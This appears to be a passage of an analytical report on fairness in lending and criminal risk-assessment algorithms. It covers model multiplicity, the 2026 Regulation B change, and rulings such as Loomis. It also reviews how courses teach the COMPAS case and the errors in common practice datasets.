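*AI and housing discrimination* (Zou and Khern-am-nuai, 2023) finds the same pattern in lending. The study applied the same causal methods to American mortgage applications from 2019 and found that Black applicants were less likely to be approved than similar applicants. A standard model trained on the lenders' decisions increased the disparity by over 13%.

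A fairness rule then cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of everyone else rose from 148,611 to 157,679. More than half of the additional approvals went to people who were not Black. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants. The false positive rate rose by 362%.

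These false positives are applicants whom the model approved and the original lender refused. Some might have repaid without difficulty, but the data don't show how many. If past lenders were prejudiced, the rule is partly meant to produce different decisions from theirs. The study therefore can't establish how much, if anything, fairness would cost a bank in defaults.

Repayment would be a better outcome to predict, but a bank observes it only for the people it approves. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. Loan officers interview them all and approve 40, of whom 36 repay. Of the 60 they refuse, another 36 would have repaid. A model trained only on the files and the completed loans will estimate that such people repay 90% of the time, when the true figure is 72%. If the bank needs 80% of borrowers to repay to break even, relying on the model will lead it to lend to all 100 and lose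 money. If lenders in the past turned away nearly everyone in some group, the model will have almost no repayment data for that group. A bank can fill the gap by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse, but it has to bear the losses.

Courts have the same problem with defendants they keep in jail, who have no chance to reoffend outside. The 2017 study had to leave out people who hadn't spent two years out of jail, unless police had already arrested them for a violent crime.

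### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Even when the outcome is measured perfectly, a fairer model isn't necessarily less accurate. Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. For example, two groups might each have 500 loan applicants, 400 of whom would repay. If one model wrongly rejects 40 applicants from the first group and another wrongly rejects 20 from each group, and neither makes any other mistakes, they are equally accurate, but the second model's mistakes are evenly divided between the groups.

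| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants refused, group A | 20 | 40 |
| Good applicants refused, group B | 60 | 40 |
| Bad applicants approved, each group | 10 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate, group A | 78% | 74% |
| Approval rate, group B | 70% | 74% |

A bank that trained only the first model might blame the 8-point gap on the applicants. If it also trained the second, it could remove the gap without making more mistakes, although 20 good applicants in group A would no longer get loans.

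*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) tests how often such alternatives exist. For almost every combination of model type and dataset, accuracy differed by less than 5% between the best and worst models, while the disparity between groups varied much more. Choosing the model with the smallest disparity therefore usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The main exception was one type of model on mortgage data, which could lose about 5%. The paper also puts an upper bound on what further training could gain, which can limit how long a lender needs to search.

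In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), many participants said their firms look for a less discriminatory model when tests find a disparity. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the target. Methods varied widely between firms, and so did their chances of success. Participants also complained that regulators had given them little guidance on testing for disparities.

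The experimental results may not carry over to large lenders. The 2025 paper used small public datasets, while a large lender may have millions of records with detailed credit histories. A model trained on better data might have fewer equally good alternatives. When a lender picks the fairest of thousands of candidate models, that model's apparent fairness is also partly luck, so the lender needs to check it on applicants not used in the search. Even a 1% loss of performance can be expensive for a large bank.

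### How far a search can go

A search cannot remove every disparity when base rates differ. Matsui Smola and Smola's limit on approximate fairness, covered in the discussion of the impossibility theorems, shows how much information predictions must lose to keep the remaining disparities small. Suppose a regulator caps the sum of two gaps between groups at 3 percentage points: the gap in positive rates, and the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. If base rates differ by 12 points, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 3/12, or 25 percentage points. If they differ by 30 points, the maximum is 10. The same fairness standard therefore sacrifices more information when base rates differ more.

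A designer can always increase fairness by accepting this tradeoff. Starting from decisions with equal error rates, the designer could pick half of the people at random and give them all the same decision. That would halve both the gap in positive rates and the difference between the true and false positive rates.

Many models are far from the limit. Matsui Smola and Smola tested several methods for removing information about group membership from the data, and most of the results fell well short of it. A better method might have produced more informative decisions with no more unfairness. Model multiplicity is therefore compatible with the limit. If a model falls short, a search can find a fairer model whose decisions are about as informative, but once a model reaches the limit, any further gain in fairness makes its decisions less informative.

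The limit also depends on how the outcome is measured. In the policing example, rearrest rates differ by 12.5 points, about the same as in Broward, so the limit seems to require giving something up. But the two groups reoffend at the same true rate, so a tool that predicted reoffending instead of rearrest could treat them alike without giving anything up. Nobody knows the true difference in Broward, and for violent crime it could be larger than the difference in arrest records.

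## What the law allows

A lender that finds a way to close a gap between groups still has to check that the method is legal. American discrimination law has two main doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Neither doctrine exactly matches any of the statistical definitions of fairness. A lender that tries to avoid disparate impact can end up committing disparate treatment.

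### A minimum loan size

Suppose a bank refuses mortgages under $150,000. It has 100 white and 100 Black applicants, all of whom could repay. The minimum excludes 10 white and 40 Black applicants, because homes in the city's Black neighbourhoods are cheaper.

The bank commits disparate treatment if it enforces the minimum only against Black applicants, or if it applies the minimum to everyone but chose it to keep Black applicants out.

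If the bank had no such motive, the applicants can only claim disparate impact. They must first show that the minimum excludes more of a protected group. The bank can then defend the minimum, perhaps by showing that a small loan costs almost as much to process as a large one. The applicants can still win if a less harmful rule would meet the same need. For example, a $75,000 minimum with a flat processing fee might exclude only 5 white and 20 Black applicants.

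The doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for jobs that didn't need one. In North Carolina, where the company operated, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school.

The bank could also keep the $150,000 minimum and waive it for Black applicants. That would remove the burden on them, but the bank would then refuse a white applicant who wanted $120,000 and approve a Black applicant with the same finances. Separate score thresholds by race, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, have the same legal problem.

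The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Court held that discarding the results for that reason was itself disparate treatment, which an employer can justify only with strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The classroom repair is also illegal for employment tests. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex.

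Lowering the minimum to $75,000 for everyone is legally much safer. The bank may have considered race when it chose the new rule, but no applicant's race affects the decision on their application. The same reasoning supports searching for a less discriminatory model, as long as the model itself doesn't use race.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal agencies gave employers a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. With group a as the group selected most often, a firm passes if

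P(*D* = 1 | *A* = b) / P(*D* = 1 | *A* = a) ≥ 0.8

Demographic parity would require a ratio of 1, so the four-fifths rule is a looser version of it. The $150,000 minimum fails the rule because 60/90 is 67%, and the $75,000 minimum passes because 80/95 is 84%. Lenders often calculate this ratio for their approvals, although the rule was written for employment.

The bank with three score bands approved 80% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 62.5%. It could raise the ratio to the 80% needed to pass by making 140 more loans to group B, at a cost of 140, or by refusing 175 more people in group A, at a cost of about 44. As with full demographic parity, the cheaper option helps nobody in group B. Either change would be disparate treatment if the bank made it by using a different threshold for each group.

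The result can depend on whether the bank counts approvals or refusals. If it approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 92%, which easily passes the four-fifths test, yet the bank refuses the second group five times as often. A firm that fails the test may have a good justification, and one that passes may still face a claim. Treating four-fifths as the legal definition of disparate impact leaves out the two questions that decide many cases: whether the rule is justified and whether a better one exists.

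### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has banned lending discrimination based on sex since 1974 and race since 1976. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, ended that recognition with a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that ECOA doesn't provide for the effects test.

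The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the law. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, a phrase that describes an effect. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, and the bureau takes that phrase to refer to the lender's reasons. The 1977 rule had relied on congressional committee reports, one of which said courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The bureau gives these reports much less weight than the text of ECOA.

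It also argues that fear of disparate-impact claims discourages lenders from adopting policies that would expand credit and pushes them to consider race when they design policies, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. An April 2025 executive order had already directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. America's Credit Unions' *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers* welcomes the rule for similar reasons, saying it will reduce uncertainty and avoid discouraging inclusive credit programmes.

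Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule. The critics' best textual argument is that the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgages, which, like ECOA, has no wording about effects. The bureau answers that this part contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has nothing comparable. Critics also point out that courts setting punitive damages under ECOA must consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The bureau replies that intent comes in degrees, from recklessness to deliberate harm.

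Earlier court decisions slightly favour the critics. Two federal appeals courts found that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, but neither analysed the text closely, and the Supreme Court vacated one of the decisions on other grounds. Two more assumed that it does without deciding the question. A 2024 Supreme Court ruling means judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so courts may reject the bureau's view. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

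The bureau's argument from the text of the law is stronger than its argument about practical effects. Opponents complained that its proposal gave no examples of lenders considering race to avoid liability. The bureau expects lenders to spend less on compliance, but it said it lacked the data to quantify the savings, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The new rule still forbids neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies as proxies in order to favour or harm a protected group. In the earlier example of a bank that scored people by neighbourhood and ignored their income, the bank broke the law if it ignored income to avoid Black customers. But if its designer forgot to include income, the applicants it refused now have no claim under ECOA. Critics say intent is especially hard to prove for automated models. A model that learned from repayment records has no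 motive, so an applicant would have to prove the intent of the people who built it or chose to use it.

Mortgage applicants are better protected than most other credit applicants because they can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. That law doesn't cover ordinary car loans or credit cards, so the change matters more for those kinds of credit.

### Programmes for particular groups

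Regulation B used to give lenders a legal way to favour a disadvantaged group. A for-profit bank could open a "special purpose credit program" for a group such as Black first-time buyers if its members would probably be refused a loan under the bank's usual standards or get one on worse terms. This came close to what defenders of demographic parity want, because it raised one group's approvals without refusing more people in another.

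For-profit programmes can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They can use other protected traits, such as religion, only if the lender has evidence that each borrower would otherwise go without credit because of that trait. In June the bureau also withdrew its guidance on these programmes, according to *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (PYMNTS, 2026). The bureau believes few such programmes exist and expects the overall effect on lending to be small.

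A lender can still design a programme for people with little credit history, whatever their race. In the three-band example, the programme could reach the applicants in group B who were denied loans because they had little credit history. It would also be open to people in group A in the same position, so it would narrow the gap less than a programme for group B alone.

The federal housing department is investigating Wells Fargo's programmes to expand home ownership among households of colour. California and other states wrote to the bank on 18 November to oppose the investigation (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices*, 2026).

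### Lawsuits and state law

On 29 October the civil rights group National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued the bureau in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) sets out their objections in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent them. They object to the end of the effects test, the limits on credit programmes and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. The new ban covers only words and images, while the old one also stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighbourhoods when they advertised or opened branches, a practice much like redlining.

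This was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Neither suit appears to have led to a ruling by early December 2026, so the rule remains in force.

The rule doesn't change state law. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending. In an earlier case involving automated lending, the student lender Earnest agreed in 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included its model's use of the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

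Mortgage lenders are trying to overturn New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. According to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, their trade association argues that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. Separate thresholds for different racial groups would put a lender in that position. But a lender can often change a policy for everyone, as the bank did with its minimum loan. If every such change would defeat a legitimate purpose, the lender has a defence under the usual disparate-impact test. The lenders' argument is more convincing if uncertainty about that defence leads them to aim for particular racial totals.

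For American lenders in December 2026, the definitions fare roughly as follows.

| Definition | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Leaving the trait out | Required for race and sex when scoring applicants; a sound scoring system may use age if it doesn't count against older people |
| Demographic parity | Not required, though unequal approval rates can support a disparate-impact claim under housing law or some state laws |
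| Equalized odds and equal opportunity | Not required; a lender can look for a race-blind model that comes closer to them |
| Calibration by race | Not required; a lender can't achieve it by adding race to the model |
| Individual fairness | Close in spirit to the ban on disparate treatment, but the law supplies no general measure of similarity |

Bakker and colleagues found that Black borrowers with a score of 650 missed payments more often than white borrowers with the same score. A lender could calibrate the scores by converting them into risks separately for each race, but that would be illegal and would also lower approvals of Black applicants. The lawful way to correct the scores is to find better information that isn't about race.

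### Risk scores after *Loomis*

The leading American case on COMPAS is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in July 2016, two months after ProPublica's report. The trial judge had mentioned Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process because the company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, the scores relied on data about groups, and the tool took sex into account.

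The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges can use the scores. Judges can use a score to help decide whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community, but not to determine whether the person goes to prison or for how long. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply because deciding that someone can safely stay in the community is often the same as deciding not to send them to prison.

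Reports that include a COMPAS score must carry written warnings to judges that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that its makers designed it for prison service decisions rather than sentencing. The reports must also mention that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk. They don't have to give the error rates or explain what a judge should do about them.

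The court accepted that including a defendant's sex made the tool more accurate. Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, so the court didn't decide whether unequal treatment of men and women, or unequal error rates by race, would be unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

No American appeals court appears to have settled the question about error rates since. A defendant who raised it would face two difficult precedents. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police had failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants, but the Supreme Court held that an unequal effect doesn't violate equal protection without a discriminatory purpose. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), it upheld a death sentence that the defendant had challenged using statistics about race from across Georgia. ProPublica's figures alone would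 probably not be enough. A court that tried to equalize the error rates by using a different cut-off for each race would be classifying people by race, which is constitutional only in very narrow circumstances.

Canada's Supreme Court dealt more directly with fairness between groups in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that the prison service had assessed him with tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. The court ruled that the service had broken its legal duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, but it rejected his constitutional claims. The ruling was about whether scores were valid for a group, which is closer to calibration than to equal error rates.

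### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect fraud. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned tools that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Tools that assess the risk of reoffending on a broader basis are legal, but they count as high-risk when law enforcement authorities use them. A tool like COMPAS could therefore be either banned or classed as high-risk, depending on how much it relies on facts about a person's offences.

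Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases. Under strict conditions, they can use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Where appropriate, developers must state in the instructions how well the system performs for particular groups. Banks that use credit-scoring systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. The act doesn't specify which rates must be equal, so a developer could comply by testing for calibration, equal error rates or both.

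These duties were due to apply to credit scoring and criminal risk assessment from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. Other European law already prohibits neutral lending rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim, much as in American disparate-impact law. In 2011 the EU's highest court ended insurers' right to charge men and women different premiums, even where the difference reflected their actual risks. Wisconsin's court, by contrast, accepted the use of sex as a factor because it improved accuracy.

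The AI Act leaves most requirements for self-driving cars to vehicle-approval law. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving covers the classroom dilemma. It made the ethics commission's ban on weighing lives by personal features legally binding, so a car sold there could not prioritize sparing the young, as Moral Machine participants preferred.

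## What students learn from the cases

The law mostly leaves open which definition of fairness to use, and courses usually ask students to choose. Instructors have published many exercises for this, but there is very little evidence about what students learn from them.

### Three ways to teach COMPAS

Downey's *Recidivism Case Study* is a set of programming notebooks for a data science class at Olin College. In the first notebook, students reproduce ProPublica's error rates. In the second, they reproduce the *Washington Post* analysis, which found similar predictive values for both races. In the third, they compare men with women and work out why the two tests of fairness conflict. An optional notebook proves that a group's base rate and error rates determine its predictive values. Downey spread the material over three class sessions, with slides and a discussion. Students calculate both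 sides' figures from the same data before they argue about them.

Lee, Du and Guerzhoy (2020), in *Auditing the COMPAS Recidivism Risk Assessment Tool*, describe an assignment they gave first-year students in a class with no programming or statistics prerequisites. Students check the COMPAS scores against several definitions of fairness and then build their own model to predict rearrest. They treat the statistical method as a black box that takes in old cases and returns predictions. Finally, they adjust the model's thresholds until Black and white defendants have equal false positive rates, and look at what else has changed.

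This assignment covers the repair as well as the problem. Lee and colleagues say the repair has only a marginal effect on accuracy, but a repair can change how people are classified without changing accuracy. If a new threshold clears 300 people who would not reoffend and 300 who would, accuracy stays the same. Lee and colleagues also tell instructors that a classifier can generally satisfy only one measure of fairness at a time. This is too strong, because Chouldechova's first option equalizes both predictive values and false positive rates, and lets false negative rates differ.

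The third format is a course for computing undergraduates at the University of Padua. In *The COMPAS case*, Rodà describes its five steps, most of which undermine a conclusion students have just reached. Students first see ProPublica's photographs of a Black woman with a high score and a white man with a low one, both arrested for petty theft. Most quickly conclude that COMPAS discriminates, so the instructor shows them two people from the same records with the opposite pattern. They then study the distribution of scores, the error rates and Northpointe's reply. By then many students think COMPAS is fair, and the instructor gives them the figures for women. The course ends with the distinction judges in *Loomis* drew between considering a score and relying on it. Students are asked whether an overworked judge would keep to that distinction.

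The comparison by sex, which Downey's students also make, may be the most useful part of either course. Rodà calculates only the predictive values, but students could calculate the error rates from the same counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 37.9% | 40.4% |
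| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 65.4% | 51.7% |

COMPAS has similar error rates for men and women but very different predictive values, the reverse of the pattern for race. A student who sided with ProPublica on race should therefore find little wrong with how the tool treats women, while a student who sided with Northpointe should find it too harsh on them. Neither test alone justifies condemning the tool on both race and sex, or clearing it on both.

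Another of Rodà's exercises is less successful. In it, a hypothetical tool flags 20 of 100 Green people and 20 of 100 Purple people, and in each group 5 of the 20 people flagged do not reoffend. Because 40 Green people reoffend and only 20 Purple people do, the false positive rate is 8.3% for Green and 6.3% for Purple. Rodà calls the tool fair by design and concludes that unequal false positive rates needn't mean discrimination. Hedden's coin example supports the same conclusion, but "fair by design" here just means demographic parity, one of the disputed definitions. The tool also misses 25 of the 40 Green reoffenders and only 5 of the 20 Purple ones.

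The example also does not explain the Broward figures. COMPAS wrongly flagged 22% of all Black defendants and 14% of all white defendants, so more false positives contributed to the higher Black false positive rate. This contradicts Rodà's suggestion that the rate may reflect a smaller number of non-reoffenders instead.

### Evidence on learning

None of these three accounts tests what students learned. The closest thing to a test is *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025), which surveyed students in the first and last weeks of a graduate machine-learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder. The students predicted cancer survival, judged how employable people seemed in job interviews and detected depression from speech, with questions about bias along the way. The course didn't use COMPAS. Of its 86 students, 38 answered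 the first survey, 66 answered the second and 33 answered both.

In the survey, students agreed or disagreed with 28 statements about AI ethics, and their attitudes did not change significantly. They also commented on three imaginary AI systems, and researchers graded how deeply they discussed each ethical issue, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a complex analysis. The average grade rose from 1.40 to 1.60, and by about 0.29 among the 33 students who answered both surveys. Students also rated the fairness lecture 2.42 out of 3 for helpfulness, though this measures satisfaction rather than learning.

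The gain in depth is statistically significant but small, and it is hard to attribute to the course because the study had no comparison group. Jayapal and colleagues also could not tell whether students had used AI to write their answers. More importantly for the fairness cases, they had to drop fairness from the analysis because pairs of graders agreed only about half the time on how deep a comment about it was. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether students got better at reasoning about fairness. The graders' disagreement also suggests that such reasoning is hard to grade.

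Researchers have tested the general public's understanding more directly. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, explained a fairness rule for hiring to American adults and then asked nine questions about it. One question was whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. In the first survey, 147 people read about demographic parity and got an average of 6.2 questions right. That score is modest, since seven of the nine questions had only two possible answers.

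The second survey randomly assigned 349 people to one of four rules: demographic parity, equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, or equalized odds. The average score was 53%. After allowing for education, people who read about equal false negative rates scored 11 percentage points lower than those who read about demographic parity. People with a degree scored 14 points higher than those who hadn't finished high school. Unlike in the first survey, people's confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their scores.

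The comparison between rules is shaky, because the researchers dropped questions that worked badly and kept only four of the nine on false negative rates. But their explanation for the low scores is plausible. A false negative in hiring is a qualified person who gets no offer, and several participants couldn't see why an employer would turn such a person away. An instructor could avoid the double negative by stating the same rule, known as equal opportunity, as "equal shares of qualified men and women get offers".

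Saha and colleagues also found that people who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers and those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. In the second survey, the correlation between understanding a rule and liking it was only −0.11, so understanding accounted for about 1% of the variation in liking. Perhaps people who understand a rule notice its trade-offs. If so, a class that ends up less happy with every definition may have learned something that a satisfaction survey might not show.

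### Which definitions people choose

In other studies, people choose the definition they prefer after hearing the options explained. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without AI expertise chose among metrics for a credit-rating system. The most popular, with seven votes, was conditional statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates among applicants who are alike in chosen respects, such as savings and credit history. Grouped by type of metric, nine people chose a form of individual fairness, seven chose a rule for subgroups and only two chose a rule for whole groups, the type that classroom exercises mostly compare. These were individual first choices, and they showed no consensus on a metric or category.

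People may not want a single definition of fairness even for a single decision. In *I think this is fair* (2025), another credit study, participants picked metrics for each applicant characteristic they considered important, and only six made the same choice for all of them. One participant wanted equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional statistical parity for men and women, and similar treatment of people with similar credit histories. A class vote between ProPublica's and Northpointe's definitions would not reveal preferences like these.

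The largest study, *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States about three scenarios and four fairness metrics. Participants' country significantly influenced their choices, so the mostly American evidence from the smaller studies may not apply elsewhere. All three studies measured only preferences, and a popular definition could still be unfair. As with the Moral Machine, the results may also depend on which options the researchers offered.

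### Errors in the classroom data

Students who recalculate ProPublica's figures usually reproduce a mistake. The reporters collected arrest records up to the end of March 2016, so they could follow someone for two years only if that person was screened with COMPAS by about 1 April 2014. They correctly removed people screened after that date who had not reoffended, but kept those who had. For example, they kept a person screened in October 2014 and rearrested that December, but removed someone screened on the same day who was not rearrested.

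In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found 998 such reoffenders among the 7,214 people in the file. Removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The corrected counts by race give these rates.

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
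| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rates can't change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the file had the right people in that group. The false negative rates barely change, because the extra reoffenders in the file had much the same scores as the other reoffenders.

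Northpointe's figures change more. About half of the people labeled higher-risk did not reoffend, compared with roughly 40% in the published file, and the gap between the races' predictive values grows from 4 points to 6. The arithmetic conflict also becomes slightly stronger, because the ratio between the groups' odds of reoffending, the first factor in Chouldechova's equation, rises from 1.63 to 1.73.

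The correction hardly affects the dispute over definitions, but it matters a great deal for exercises about where to set the threshold. Reoffenders start to outnumber other people at a score of about 5 in the published file and about 7 in the corrected file. A class that used the published file and chose to detain everyone more likely than not to reoffend would set its cut-off about two points too low.

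Northpointe missed the mistake when it analysed the data, as did Flores and colleagues. Rodà's 2025 article still gives students the uncorrected counts. A class could find the error with Barenstein's method of plotting the screening dates separately for people who did and did not reoffend. One of the two graphs is empty after 1 April 2014.

German Credit is the usual dataset for lending exercises, but the widely used version has severe errors in the descriptions of what its codes mean, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). A student can therefore calculate everything correctly and still misdescribe the applicants. The repository now offers a corrected version. The documentation for rchallenge's *german*, a copy of the data for the programming language R, credits the correction to Grömping.

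Even the corrected data can mislead students. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, and the sample deliberately includes far more bad loans than the bank's normal share, 300 out of 1,000. If, for example, only 5% of the bank's loans actually went bad, a model calibrated to the sample would estimate applicants' average risk at about 30%, six times the true rate. Students can use the data to practise calculating error rates, but not to decide whom a bank should have approved.

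### Whether to use COMPAS as a practice dataset

*It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, objects to treating court records as a generic benchmark, a problem that correcting the file would not fix. Computer scientists often test a new fairness method on COMPAS because earlier papers did, and reviewers may expect it, but they lose track of what the records describe. Some papers have treated a high-risk label as the outcome a defendant would want, because "positive" usually means something good in other datasets. Others count being granted bail as a good result, although many defendants can't afford it and stay in jail.

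The court setting also affects which numbers are relevant. A judge at a bail hearing wants to know what will happen before the trial, but ProPublica's two-year window includes arrests after the case has closed. A programmer may adopt both this window and the threshold of 5 without noticing that they are choices. Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use COMPAS as a generic example and suggest well-designed simulations instead. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) is slightly less critical. It credits the data with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but also describes serious limits to their use as an all-purpose benchmark.

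Their criticism is aimed at research papers and applies unevenly to teaching. It is fair to a first-year programming assignment in which students could equalize two rates without learning what happens at a bail hearing. It applies less to Padua's course, which ends with the question of how judges use the score. An instructor who only wants students to practise the arithmetic could use invented data just as well.

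### Whether the cases teach students to expect a formula

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) is based on an optional course for mathematicians at Cambridge that teaches COMPAS as one of its cases. Chiodo estimates that a mathematics student attempts about 5,000 advanced exercises by graduation, nearly all of which supply exactly the information needed and have a definite answer. Chiodo argues that after enough of this training, students may stop asking why anyone wants a problem solved or whether something important is missing.

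The habits that make someone good at mathematics can become weaknesses. A student used to discarding irrelevant details may also discard details that matter most to a defendant. The standard COMPAS exercise seems open to this objection, since students receive a completed prediction table and only have to divide. Chiodo's figure of 5,000 exercises is a rough estimate, and his argument relies on experience of teaching mathematicians, not on a study comparing students with and without this training.

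When the Cambridge students first see a mathematical definition of fairness, they tend to think it is a great advance. The lecturer then shows them that combining two fair procedures can produce an unfair one. For example, a firm might hire only people who pass two tests, each of which passes half of the men and half of the women. If the same men pass both tests but no woman passes both, the firm hires half of the men and none of the women. The lecturer also shows that the main definitions of fairness are inconsistent with one another, and suggests that fairness may not have a clear-cut mathematical solution.

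Chiodo also describes a company that defends itself in court by proving that its hiring algorithm is fair. The proof is correct, but it uses only one of several conflicting definitions of fairness, and a judge without mathematical training may not know to ask about the others.

That example also supports the best reply to the criticism, that people need the arithmetic to see that there is a choice to make. A student who has only read about COMPAS might reasonably think that a more careful programmer could satisfy everyone. The Making of Race's *Case Study*, a class exercise on a City University of New York website, takes this approach. Students write a one-sentence definition of fairness before they see any figures. They then calculate each side's rates, explain why both sets of rates can't be equal across groups when base rates differ, and argue for the standard a court should require. The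 exercise presents that decision as a value judgment with no neutral answer.

Chiodo uses the conflict between definitions for much the same purpose, so the two sides mostly disagree about where a lesson should stop. An assignment that ends when the false positive rates match does suggest that fairness is a number to get right, but this is much less likely if students go on to discuss who is worse off when the rates are matched and why that is acceptable. The New York exercise has a narrower limitation, because students choose between two standards for a risk score and spend little time on whether the court should be detaining these people at all.
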